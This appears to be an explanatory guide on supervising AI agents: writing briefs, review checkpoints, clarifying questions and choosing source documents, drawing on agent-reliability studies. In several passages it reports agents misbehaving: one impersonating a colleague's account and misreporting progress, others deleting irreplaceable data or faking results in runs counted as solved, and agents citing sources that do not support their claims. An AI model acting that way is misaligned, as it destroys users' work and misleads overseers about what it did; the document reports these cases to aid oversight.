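# Supervising AI agents at work: briefing, review checkpoints and redirection

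## What it means to supervise an agent at work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It runs searches, reads and edits files, runs programs or operates a browser, and uses each result to choose its next action. The supervisor is the person who sets the task, reviews the work and can change its course. A chatbot user reads each answer before anything else happens, but an agent's supervisor may see nothing for minutes or hours. In that time the agent makes decisions the supervisor didn't know would be needed, such as which of two conflicting figures to use or when the job is finished. Supervision means shaping and checking those decisions, and much of it happens before the agent starts.

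### The work cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a task. A program called the harness assembles a text containing general instructions, tool descriptions, permission rules and the user's request, and sends it to a large language model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message without requesting another tool call.

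A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message from its supervisor and stopping to reply. It may contain a single tool call or, as Bolin notes, hundreds, and the reply may be a question or a report of finished work.

A model's context is all the text it has available when it chooses its next step. Text that enters the context stays there and can affect later choices. If the agent misreads a document at step 10, the misreading is still in the context at step 11, alongside the supervisor's request, and nothing marks it as less reliable. The context also has a maximum length. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness replaces the accumulated text with a shorter summary, a process engineers call compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to another widely used coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at this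 point. The summary can therefore keep a wrong conclusion but omit the instruction that would have ruled it out.

### Why an early wrong choice matters

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For 81 more steps it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Waiting was sensible given the agent's belief that Alex had received the question.

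*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often agents make a mistake right after a wrong step than after a correct one. The study collected 2,518 agent runs, with every step labeled correct or incorrect in the two larger groups, software engineering and tasks in a computer terminal. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%.

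Some of that jump probably has other causes. Hard tasks produce more errors of every kind, so errors would cluster in them anyway. The labelling rule also counts a step as wrong if it leads away from any path that could still solve the task, and a step is more likely to meet that condition once a run is off course. But the work cycle is a good reason to think that much of the effect is real, and another result supports this. When Rahman and colleagues had AI models sort the mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones, the share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

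Reading the end of a run is a poor way to find such errors, because the final step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents and found that the fault that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only seven. An AI model annotated the runs, and the researchers reported no human check of agreement, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They did compare the model's annotations of 88 runs with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, and where they differed, the model usually placed the origin earlier. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that first errors concentrate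 early in a run and that accuracy per step does not recover afterwards.

This is a strong argument for checking an agent's work early, but a weaker one for checking only then, because in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually with no single turning point.

### Looking, stopping and going back

The trace is the record of the agent's steps, tool use and stated reasons. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. A supervisor can read the trace during the run or afterwards without holding up the agent.

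A review checkpoint stops the agent until a person has looked at its work or at the action it plans to take. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word in this sense when it describes agents that pause for human feedback "at checkpoints". The company's Claude Code documentation instead uses "checkpoint" for a stored copy of the work that the user can return to. "Saved state" is a clearer name for that copy, since saving it neither stops the agent nor shows a person anything.

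Restoring a saved state also undoes only some of an agent's changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves a state before each prompt from the user and can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring reverses edits the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made by running shell commands or changes to remote systems such as databases. An agent that works for hours on a single prompt has only one restore point for that work, at the beginning. Even a complete restore may not help if the fault is in the plan. From reading their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, they judged that the agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

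An interruption is a message or stop command from the supervisor that reaches the agent before its turn ends. Anthropic describes two kinds in Claude Code. Pressing the escape key cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. If the supervisor types a message without stopping the agent, the message waits in a queue until the current tool calls finish, and the agent then reads it within the same turn.

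A redirection is a message that changes what the agent does next, either to correct an error or to reflect a changed goal. A supervisor often interrupts the agent to redirect it but can also wait until the end of the turn, and may interrupt only to ask a question.

### What supervisors do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight: control before the task, joint planning, monitoring during the run and review afterwards. The paper, by three researchers at Microsoft, draws on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025.

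Before a task, people control an agent through settings and written rules, such as a list of things the agent may never delete or a file that explains the project. One developer considered that file his most important asset and revised it constantly. Another used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent would do. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to habit, because most participants steered the agent through each task's prompt and made little use of standing instructions. At least one didn't have much choice, since another team had set up his agent.

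In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, or the developer splits the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One participant had learned to do this after an agent working alone made an important technical decision in one part of the project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. Developers found it hard to know how much detail to give. If they gave too little, the agent filled the gaps badly, but at some point explaining took more effort than the agent saved. Developers also struggled to spell out what they took for granted. One participant gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may build exactly that route, whereas a programmer would have seen that the length of the stop should be adjustable.

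Participants rarely monitored the agent during a run. Most never set out to read its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked mostly skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small. On production software, developers usually delegated work that took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute, which is short enough to just wait for the result. Participants who did notice trouble relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The reasons stated in the trace were not always reliable, since an agent could be wrong about why it had done something and sound just as confident. Correcting the agent midway was also disappointing. One developer found that it did not get back on track even with the right information, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

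Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They reviewed more strictly when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code for production systems, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Code they had not written was slow to understand, so even changing a font size could take quite some time. Each correction also required another full review, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

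Faced with this load, the developers took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had then done.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know, and one took agreement between two different agents as added assurance.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than a person can read. That seems a fair description of the developers' situation, but some of the shortcuts are more reliable than others. Passed tests are evidence about what the tests cover but prove little beyond that, and several participants said that the method is only as good as the tests. Rahman and colleagues found runs that counted as solved in which the agent had destroyed data or faked its result; in one,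 it freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. Such cases were uncommon, with 65 unsafe actions flagged in the whole collection, but most of the damage was irreversible. Reviewing the plan instead of the work seems weaker still, because it assumes the agent followed the plan, which is one of the things a reviewer needs to check.

The study has clear limits. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. All were heavy users by the researchers' standard, and 16 of them used agents at least several times a week. Most had generous budgets, so the cost of running an agent hardly affected their decisions. The division into stages partly reflects the interview guide, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run. The tasks were also small, which limits the finding on monitoring most.

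Other studies of developers support the emphasis on planning but give mixed evidence on monitoring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 people, concludes that experienced developers keep control through planning and active supervision, though they do not always read the code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers concentrate their effort in the plan and either share supervision with agents or put it into reusable materials. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), however, 57% of developers reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. Longer tasks might explain the difference from the Microsoft interviews, as might the wording, since "watching" can mean anything from a glance to close attention.

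### From software to other work

Most of the direct evidence on supervising agents comes from software, which has the unusual advantage of often breaking visibly. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agents' reasoning did not identify the mistake in 76% of cases, yet the agents solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. In terminal work, the agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. In a much smaller set of 102 scientific data analyses, they tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unrepaired.

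Writing and research are probably more like the scientific case than the software one, because no error message appears when an agent misreads a source or leaves out the document that mattered. Applying a finding about developers to this work therefore has to be justified case by case, based on what produced the finding. The finding that early errors persist probably applies, because it results from how the context works, and a writing agent has the same kind of context. The habit of skipping the trace and trusting the tests is much less useful to someone whose work has no tests.

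In an invented example, an analyst has an agent write a 12-page briefing on several countries from 40 documents, which takes about three hours. After 1 hour 48 minutes, the client replaces one of the countries. The analyst has no test suite, and the run is far longer than the typical task in the Microsoft interviews. Suppose the agent has also made a mistake, at the median point that Wang and colleagues found in failed runs. If its steps take roughly equal time, it makes the mistake after about 32 minutes and has been building on it for an hour and a quarter when the client's message arrives.

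## Writing the brief and deciding what the agent should ask

A brief is the supervisor's statement of one task. It is in the agent's context from the first step, so a gap in it can affect every later choice. A usable brief settles six things:

- the purpose, meaning the decision or use that the work will serve
- the reader, and what that reader already knows
- the scope, including the period, the places and the meaning of any term that people use in more than one way
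- the fixed limits, such as length, budget and files the agent must not touch
- the choices left to the agent, so that it does not stop to ask about them
- a test of completion that both the supervisor and the agent can apply

The agent can tell when to stop if the test of completion is specific, such as "Answer the same four questions for each country and give a document number for every figure." It is easy to write one that is too vague, such as "Cover each country thoroughly."

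People most often forget to state the scope of a request, at least in the small sample that Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* They followed three junior researchers using a research agent for two weeks, and compared each first request with the version the researcher settled on after reading an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first requests, 45% lacked a limit of scope, 37% a precise technical term and 33% a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison.

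No brief states everything. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) defines an underspecified prompt as one that omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In its example, the instructions for a trip-planning assistant set the tone and rule out transactions but don't say whether to remind travellers about visas. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that whether something is missing also depends on what other information the agent has. For instance, "Use the usual format" is a complete instruction only if the agent's context shows that format, such as in last month's briefing.

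### Why a guess is hard to spot

An agent usually fills a gap in the brief with whatever reading seems most likely. In one example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents on vague requests, the user asked for code to "organize" a list. One model asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order. Another, CodeLlama-70B, wrote code to sort the list by ID in ascending order. Such code can run without errors, but a user who reads it later cannot tell which parts came from the request.

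An agent's guesses are even harder to spot in long research tasks. Wen and colleagues took questions from three collections of research tasks and removed the scope, made technical terms vague or removed the stated preferences. Three research agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4, answered both the complete and the reduced versions, and a grading model scored every answer against the complete question. Scores fell significantly in most comparisons when the scope was missing or the technical terms were vague. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less. In the two agents that cite sources, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so checking the citations would not have shown a supervisor that the agent had guessed.

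Some of that fall was unavoidable, since nobody can answer a question about 2020 without knowing the year. The agents' reaction to the gaps is more worrying. Most often they showed no sign of noticing them, although nobody had told them to look. Their searches became broader, with fewer words from the user's request and more that appeared nowhere in the context. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were relying on what they had learned in training.

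AI reviewers also have difficulty finding an agent's guess afterwards. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted 484 conditions from 100 software specifications but left the finished code unchanged, so it still contained behaviour that was no longer specified. Eight models then compared each shortened specification with the code and listed what the specification had left open. They scored between 0.12 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the deleted conditions and penalises false alarms. A tool that grouped the code by behaviour raised the best score to 0.56. Real specifications already have gaps, so a few of the false alarms may have been correct, but the scores are still low for models released this year.

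A wrong guess does more damage when the agent works on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests in which agents received instructions of varying clarity for deploying and running software. The agents acted in 72.3% of runs when the stated intent was clear, and still acted in 58.5% when it was very vague. They acted about as often when the possible damage was limited (65.5% of runs) as when it could be broad or irreversible (64.0%). So a supervisor can't rely on an agent to become more cautious as the stakes rise.

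### What happens when agents can ask

A clarifying question is one the agent asks the supervisor because the brief leaves a choice open. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much such questions help. They took 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged complete enough to act on, and had a model write a vaguer version of each. Six models from 2024 and 2025 then tried to fix the problems under three conditions: with the full report, with the vague version and no chance to ask questions, and with the vague version and a requirement to question a simulated user who had the full report. Software tests determined whether each fix worked.

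Every model did better when it asked questions, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 made the best use of the answers, reaching 89% of its success rate on full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

Those percentages are shares of full performance, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of the gap recovered, which would be lower. If a model fixed half as many problems with the vague report as with the full one, climbing back to 80% of full performance would recover 60% of what it had lost. The simulated user also made the task easier, because it could name the files that needed changing and was probably more cooperative than a busy person.

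Requiring the agent to ask also matters, because the models almost never asked questions without an explicit prompt. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave the models either a full or a vague report and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The mild version said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong version said questions were critical to success.

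| Model | Missed gaps, mild | Needless questions, mild | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. Stronger wording made Llama ask about nearly everything, and Qwen asked no questions whatever the wording. The test counted only questions asked very early in a run, so it may have missed later ones. Still, "ask me if anything is unclear" was a weak instruction for most of these models because it relies on the agent to notice what is missing, which is what they did worst.

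When the models did ask, most got useful information, but some needed more questions than others. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions and Qwen six, for nearly the same gain in information. Claude looked through the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. DeepSeek and Qwen asked straight away, often about things they could have found in the code, and DeepSeek's questions were sometimes so technical that the user could not have known the answer. Llama asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned little. Qwen sometimes searched for a file even after the user had told it where the file was.

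In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave a separate agent the job of noticing gaps in the brief. On vague versions of problems from the same collection, their multi-agent system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4% of tasks, against 61.2% for a standard single agent. It also saved its questions for the harder tasks. Because the comparison is between two whole systems, we can't tell how much of the 8-point difference came from the answers alone. The result does suggest that it helps to have a person or another agent look for gaps in the brief before the work begins.

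The pattern is similar in office work. *π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built around five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Their short requests left out 524 preferences and constraints, which the agent could work out from files and earlier sessions or discover by asking. If it did neither, the simulated user eventually told it.

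Nine models from late 2025 and 2026 handled 43% to 67% of these hidden requirements before the user had to raise them. They did worst on the researcher's tasks, where they handled 29% to 50%. Those tasks included literature synthesis and are the closest to writing a briefing. In legal handovers, the agents met 84% of the checklist for the finished work but handled only 38% of the hidden requirements on their own. They could draft the document, but the user had to raise missing materials and follow-up work.

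The π-Bench scores need some care. An agent gets the same credit for guessing correctly as for asking, so the main score does not show how often the models asked. GPT-5.4, which scored highest for handling hidden requirements, also played the simulated user and graded the open-ended work, though expert and model audits disagreed with the grading less than 4% of the time. The simulated user always supplied missing information eventually, so the completion scores, between 52% and 68%, probably understate the harm missing information does when nobody supplies it.

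Other results from 2026 suggest that agents still have trouble noticing gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) compared ways of choosing what to ask, using agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller GPT-5 model. It reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. It also reports better results from its own method, which first searches for possible questions and then filters them. The method's developers ran the comparison, so the size of its advantage needs an independent check.

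Agents can also ask too many questions. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that turns engineering briefs into calculations of where a part needs material. When the agent was allowed to ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings without spoiling any correct results, but it also asked 45 questions whose answers were already in the briefs.

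### Specify, ask or assume

The supervisor can fill a gap in the brief before the run, have the agent ask about it, or let the agent choose and list its assumptions. Most briefs need some of each.

Specifying takes the supervisor time, sometimes more than the agent saves, as the Microsoft interviews showed. Even a carefully written brief can leave out requirements. *TestJack* (2026) examined 113 coding tasks with prompts that had been written from scratch and reviewed, and 29 still had at least one requirement that the prompt did not state and that most of the otherwise successful models skipped. Specifying makes most sense for choices the supervisor has already made and can put in a sentence, and for any action that would be hard to undo. The evidence from Wen and colleagues suggests that scope and terms should take priority over format, although format can matter just as much when a client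 has fixed it.

A question interrupts the supervisor and may leave the agent idle until the answer comes. It is worth asking when the supervisor has a preference, the agent can't find the answer itself and a wrong guess would mean redoing a lot of work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a good test for whether the supervisor has a preference. Its instructions tell the agent to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has something specific in mind. A supervisor can apply the same test while writing the brief, and then list the questions the agent should ask instead of hoping it will think of them.

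When an agent lists its assumptions and proceeds, it takes none of the supervisor's time during the run but can leave them more work afterwards. Wen and colleagues found that, in three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed anything missing. Stating the assumptions probably did not cause the loss. The researchers suggest that the agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the gap was large. Still, listing a guess does not improve it, but only makes it easier to find, and guesses the agent leaves off the list remain hard to spot.

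Agents may leave important choices off that list. In one of five cases from Sun and colleagues, a plan listed accuracy and recall as measures of success but did not rank them. Codex did not ask which mattered more on its own. It did ask when a step was added to review the plan for open choices, and the user chose accuracy. In the engineering study, restricting questions to items the agent had marked as assumptions stopped the needless questions but lost three correct results, because the agent failed to ask about items it had marked.

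Listing assumptions therefore suits choices that are easy to reverse, such as headings or the order of sections. The list is also more useful early in the work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 16 people used a side panel that showed an agent's decisions while it worked. The panel helped them notice choices they had not specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product, but they also reported a higher mental workload.

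### A two-line brief and its revision

Suppose the analyst in the invented example starts with this brief:

> Write a 12-page briefing on the client's countries from the 40 attached documents.
> Focus on the main risks and keep it clear for a busy reader.

It leaves at least five choices open:

1. What decision will the briefing serve?
2. How far back should it go?
3. What counts as a risk?
4. What should the agent do about a country that the documents barely cover?
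5. Which figure belongs in a comparison when the documents measure foreign investment in different ways?

An agent could easily respond with a general survey of elections, inflation and debt. Every figure might be correct, and the briefing would still be of little use to a client who wants to open a warehouse. The analyst knows the answers to the first three questions and can write them down. The other two depend on what is in the documents, so the agent has to read before it can ask anything useful. The invented revision reads:

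> The client's board will use this briefing to choose where to open a warehouse. Its members know logistics but not these countries. Cover January 2024 onwards. "Risk" means anything that could delay the opening or stop goods at the border. Use only the 40 documents unless I say otherwise, and stay within 12 pages. You choose the headings and the order of the countries. List any other assumptions you make, and give me the list with the draft. Read all the documents before you start writing. Then send me one message asking whether to shorten the section or look for more sources for any country with fewer than four documents, and which measure of foreign investment to use if the documents differ. Show me the options you found and wait for my answer. If either problem does not arise, tell me. The briefing is finished when you have stated, for each country, how long permits take, what delays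 goods at the border, whether local staff are available and what could close the main transport route. Give a document number for every figure, and say so where the documents have no answer.

The agent asks both questions together, so it stops only once. If the analyst is away for 20 minutes, the run takes 20 minutes longer, a small delay compared with rewriting a comparison that runs through every section. The agent may still go ahead without asking. The brief requires a message even if neither problem comes up, so if a draft arrives without one, the analyst knows to check those two choices first.

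## Choosing and supplying source material

An agent with no documents and no search tool can use only what its model learned in training. That knowledge ends at a cut-off date and leaves out anything private, such as a client's figures. Readers also can't trace a claim based on it to a passage. A search tool gives the agent newer facts and pages to cite, but the agent picks the pages. A supervisor who supplies documents decides which facts the agent can use and how recent they are, and gives readers a place to check each claim.

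These benefits depend on the agent using the documents. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a correct answer does not show that it did, because the model may have already learned the answer in training. A supervisor can tell the difference only when the document contradicts what the model learned, for example because a customs rule has changed since the training cut-off date.

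### Staying within the documents

Models often add material that isn't in the source, even when told not to. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 models from 2025. One part of the test, FACTS Grounding, gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only that document. Two AI judges failed any response that contained an unsupported claim or was too vague to be useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate, 74.2%. GPT-5 reached 69.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and o3 36.2%.

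If a response contains 30 claims and each has a 99% chance of being supported, the whole response passes only 74% of the time. A 74% pass rate therefore does not mean that 26% of the claims were unsupported.

The judges also made many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 42 of the 252 responses that people had accepted, and GPT-5 rejected 69. Of the 68 responses that people had rejected, Gemini passed 35 and GPT-5 passed 22. With judges that strict, a model that never strayed from its document would score only about 78%. The scores are probably better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them strays.

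Agents may stray from their source material partly because of alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and truthful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) links this training to summaries that silently override what a document claims. That would be a problem in a briefing that must report a ministry's claim whether or not it is true. The supervisor can ask the agent to attribute such a claim to the ministry and put any doubts in a separate note.

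### When the documents have no answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient for a question if someone could construct a plausible, definite answer from it. The answer need not be true, so a document with a wrong figure can be sufficient. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

Models from 2024 handled insufficient context badly. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of the questions when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of the drop was appropriate, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the documents didn't, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined.

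Newer models still do this. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked each question twice, once with a text that contained the answer and once with nearly the same text minus the key facts. They tested 39 open-weight models (models anyone can download), counting a model twice if it could run with or without a reasoning step. Of the 39, 34 wrongly answered without the facts more often than they wrongly declined with them. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the four parts of the test.

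| Model | Answered without the facts | Declined with the facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 57% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 17% | 9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 48% |

Qwen3.5 9B did best overall, but handled both versions of a question correctly only 64% of the time. OLMo rarely answered without the facts, mainly because it declined to answer so often. Reasoning made unsupported answers more common in 10 of the 12 models tested with and without it, so a supervisor can't assume that turning it on makes a model more careful. The tests used short questions and models working alone, and large commercial models may do better.

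Source material typically fails by covering the right subject but lacking the fact needed. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a case in which a model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but not the fundraising, and the model answered anyway.

Telling the model to decline in such cases does not always work. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that the instruction failed on small models when a passage was misleading. The researchers had replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and placed it among four passages that didn't contain the answer. Nothing in the context exposed the change, so it is hard to see how any instruction could have helped. If a source is wrong and no other source contradicts it, the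 supervisor has to catch the error when choosing the documents.

The brief in the invented example asks the agent to say where the documents have no answer. The analyst can also ask it to list the documents it checked. A person can verify an entry like "No figure for permit times; checked documents 4, 11 and 19" in a few minutes.

### Which documents to include

It is tempting to hand over everything and let the agent ignore what it doesn't need. Researchers disagree about how much harm that does.

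*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small models got worse at solving problems as the input grew, even when they could reproduce the relevant text. On one task, Llama 3 8B fell 59% below a baseline accuracy of 96%, while its score for reproducing the text fell by only 8%. The main evidence that length alone was responsible is that performance still dropped when the researchers hid the added text from the model but left the gaps where it had been.

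In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) argues that those gaps caused much of the loss in accuracy. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked five small models for the code. Neutral filler barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 96% or above for the model tested on the longest texts. Hiding the same filler lowered that model's accuracy by about 46 percentage points. When the surrounding text consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

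Most of that last drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code. The test is slightly unfair, because nothing in the text showed which code was correct, so a careful person could not have answered either. It does show that models handle unresolved contradictions badly. Liu also acknowledges that length may matter more for reasoning than for finding a fact.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment that avoids the contradictions. The researchers kept the context at a fixed length and varied the share of near matches, passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. The rest was repeated filler or random Wikipedia text. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the first near matches added. In one test at 128,000 tokens, 58% of the total loss occurred when near matches rose from none to a tenth of the added passages.

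The cause seems to be the way models weigh their context. When a model produces the next word, it gives every piece of text a score, and the right passage receives this share of the model's attention:

share = e^(score of the right passage) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the whole context

Attention grows exponentially with a passage's score, so a passage that scores 4 points higher than another gets about 55 times as much. Many unrelated passages take little attention away from the right one, but a few near matches can take most of it. In an example from Gao and colleagues with 100 distracting passages, turning ten of them into near matches cuts the right passage's share of attention by 76%.

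*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) supports this explanation. Replacing the closest competing passages with weaker competitors from the same collection improved the answers when the number and length of passages were held fixed.

Length itself seems to be a smaller problem for recent commercial models. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of linked facts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the test was too small to show whether this was a real decline or chance. Task difficulty matters too. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on long inputs, but their scores dropped sharply when the tasks became harder.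 In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), added text hurt performance much more on questions that required combining facts than on simple look-ups, and comparing several countries mostly involves combining facts.

This suggests that a supervisor should worry less about the page count than about near matches, such as last year's edition of a report or a press article that repeats half of another document. Removing only some of the near matches may help little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the text, and that removing near matches made a substantial difference only when almost none were left. They tested open models on short questions, so the threshold may differ for an agent writing a briefing.

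In the invented example, the analyst spends half an hour sorting the 40 documents before sending the brief:

- Six predate January 2024 and contain no rule that is still in force.
- Five are press articles that repeat reports already in the pile.
- Five have nothing about permits, borders, staff or transport.

That leaves 24 documents. The analyst keeps the other 16 in a folder the agent can't open, because a document that looks redundant may contain a figure that appears nowhere else. The analyst also changes "the 40 documents" in the brief to "the 24 listed documents".

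### When documents disagree

Without a rule for which sources to trust, models apply their own preferences. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims from different kinds of source and found that, overall, they preferred governments, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred better-known sources.

That order is sensible for many questions, but models don't reliably judge sources well. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently trusted the more reliable source. Llama models favoured whichever source came earlier, and GPT-4o often favoured the last one. Asking a model to assess its sources may not help much. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers, and the score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

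The supervisor therefore needs to rank the sources, and a single ranking may not be enough. Suppose that a ministry gives 30 days as the time to obtain a warehouse permit, while a freight association's survey of its members found an average of 75. The ministry is the better authority on the legal deadline, but a board deciding when a warehouse could open needs the survey. The invented analyst sorts the 24 documents into three groups and adds this rule to the brief:

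> Group A is laws and official statistics, group B is surveys and reports that explain their method, and group C is press articles. Prefer A for what the law requires and B for how long something takes in practice. Use C only where A and B don't cover the point. Within a group, use the most recent document. Never average conflicting figures. If two documents in the same group differ by more than 10%, give both figures with their dates and add the conflict to your list of assumptions.

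The last sentence is there because the newest document may be the one with the mistake. If the agent always settled conflicts between documents by rule, the analyst would not learn about them.

### Whole documents or a search

The supervisor can have the agent read the documents in full, or search them and load only the passages that match. Full reading gives the model every fact, along with every passage that nearly matches what it needs. It also fills the context, so the harness replaces older text with a summary sooner. Searching keeps the context short, but the agent can miss a passage that uses different words from its query. If the agent then reports that "the documents have no figure", that may only mean the search did not find one.

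The closest evidence comes from agents searching the web. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tool calls an agent could make before writing its report and checked how often the cited pages supported the claims. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 79% with two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on the right topic.

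Onweller and colleagues think the volume of material overwhelmed the models. The volume probably contributed, but an agent that searches more may also make more claims, and more difficult ones. The paper does not report how many citations there were at each level. The experiment also does not compare searching with full reading, so while it is evidence against unlimited searching, it doesn't show that an agent should read everything.

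For a collection of this size, it makes sense to combine full reading with search. If the 24 invented documents average ten pages, they come to very roughly 130,000 tokens, which many current models can hold at once. But a passage on permits in one country can distract the agent when the question is about permits in another. The analyst can reduce this risk by having the agent read one country's documents in full and record the facts. Each country needs a fresh run, with only the recorded facts carried forward, because text stays in the context after the agent has used it. After the last country, the agent can search the whole collection for anything missing from the record.

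### A passage for every claim

Research agents often cite sources that don't support their claims. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on web research. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini did worst.

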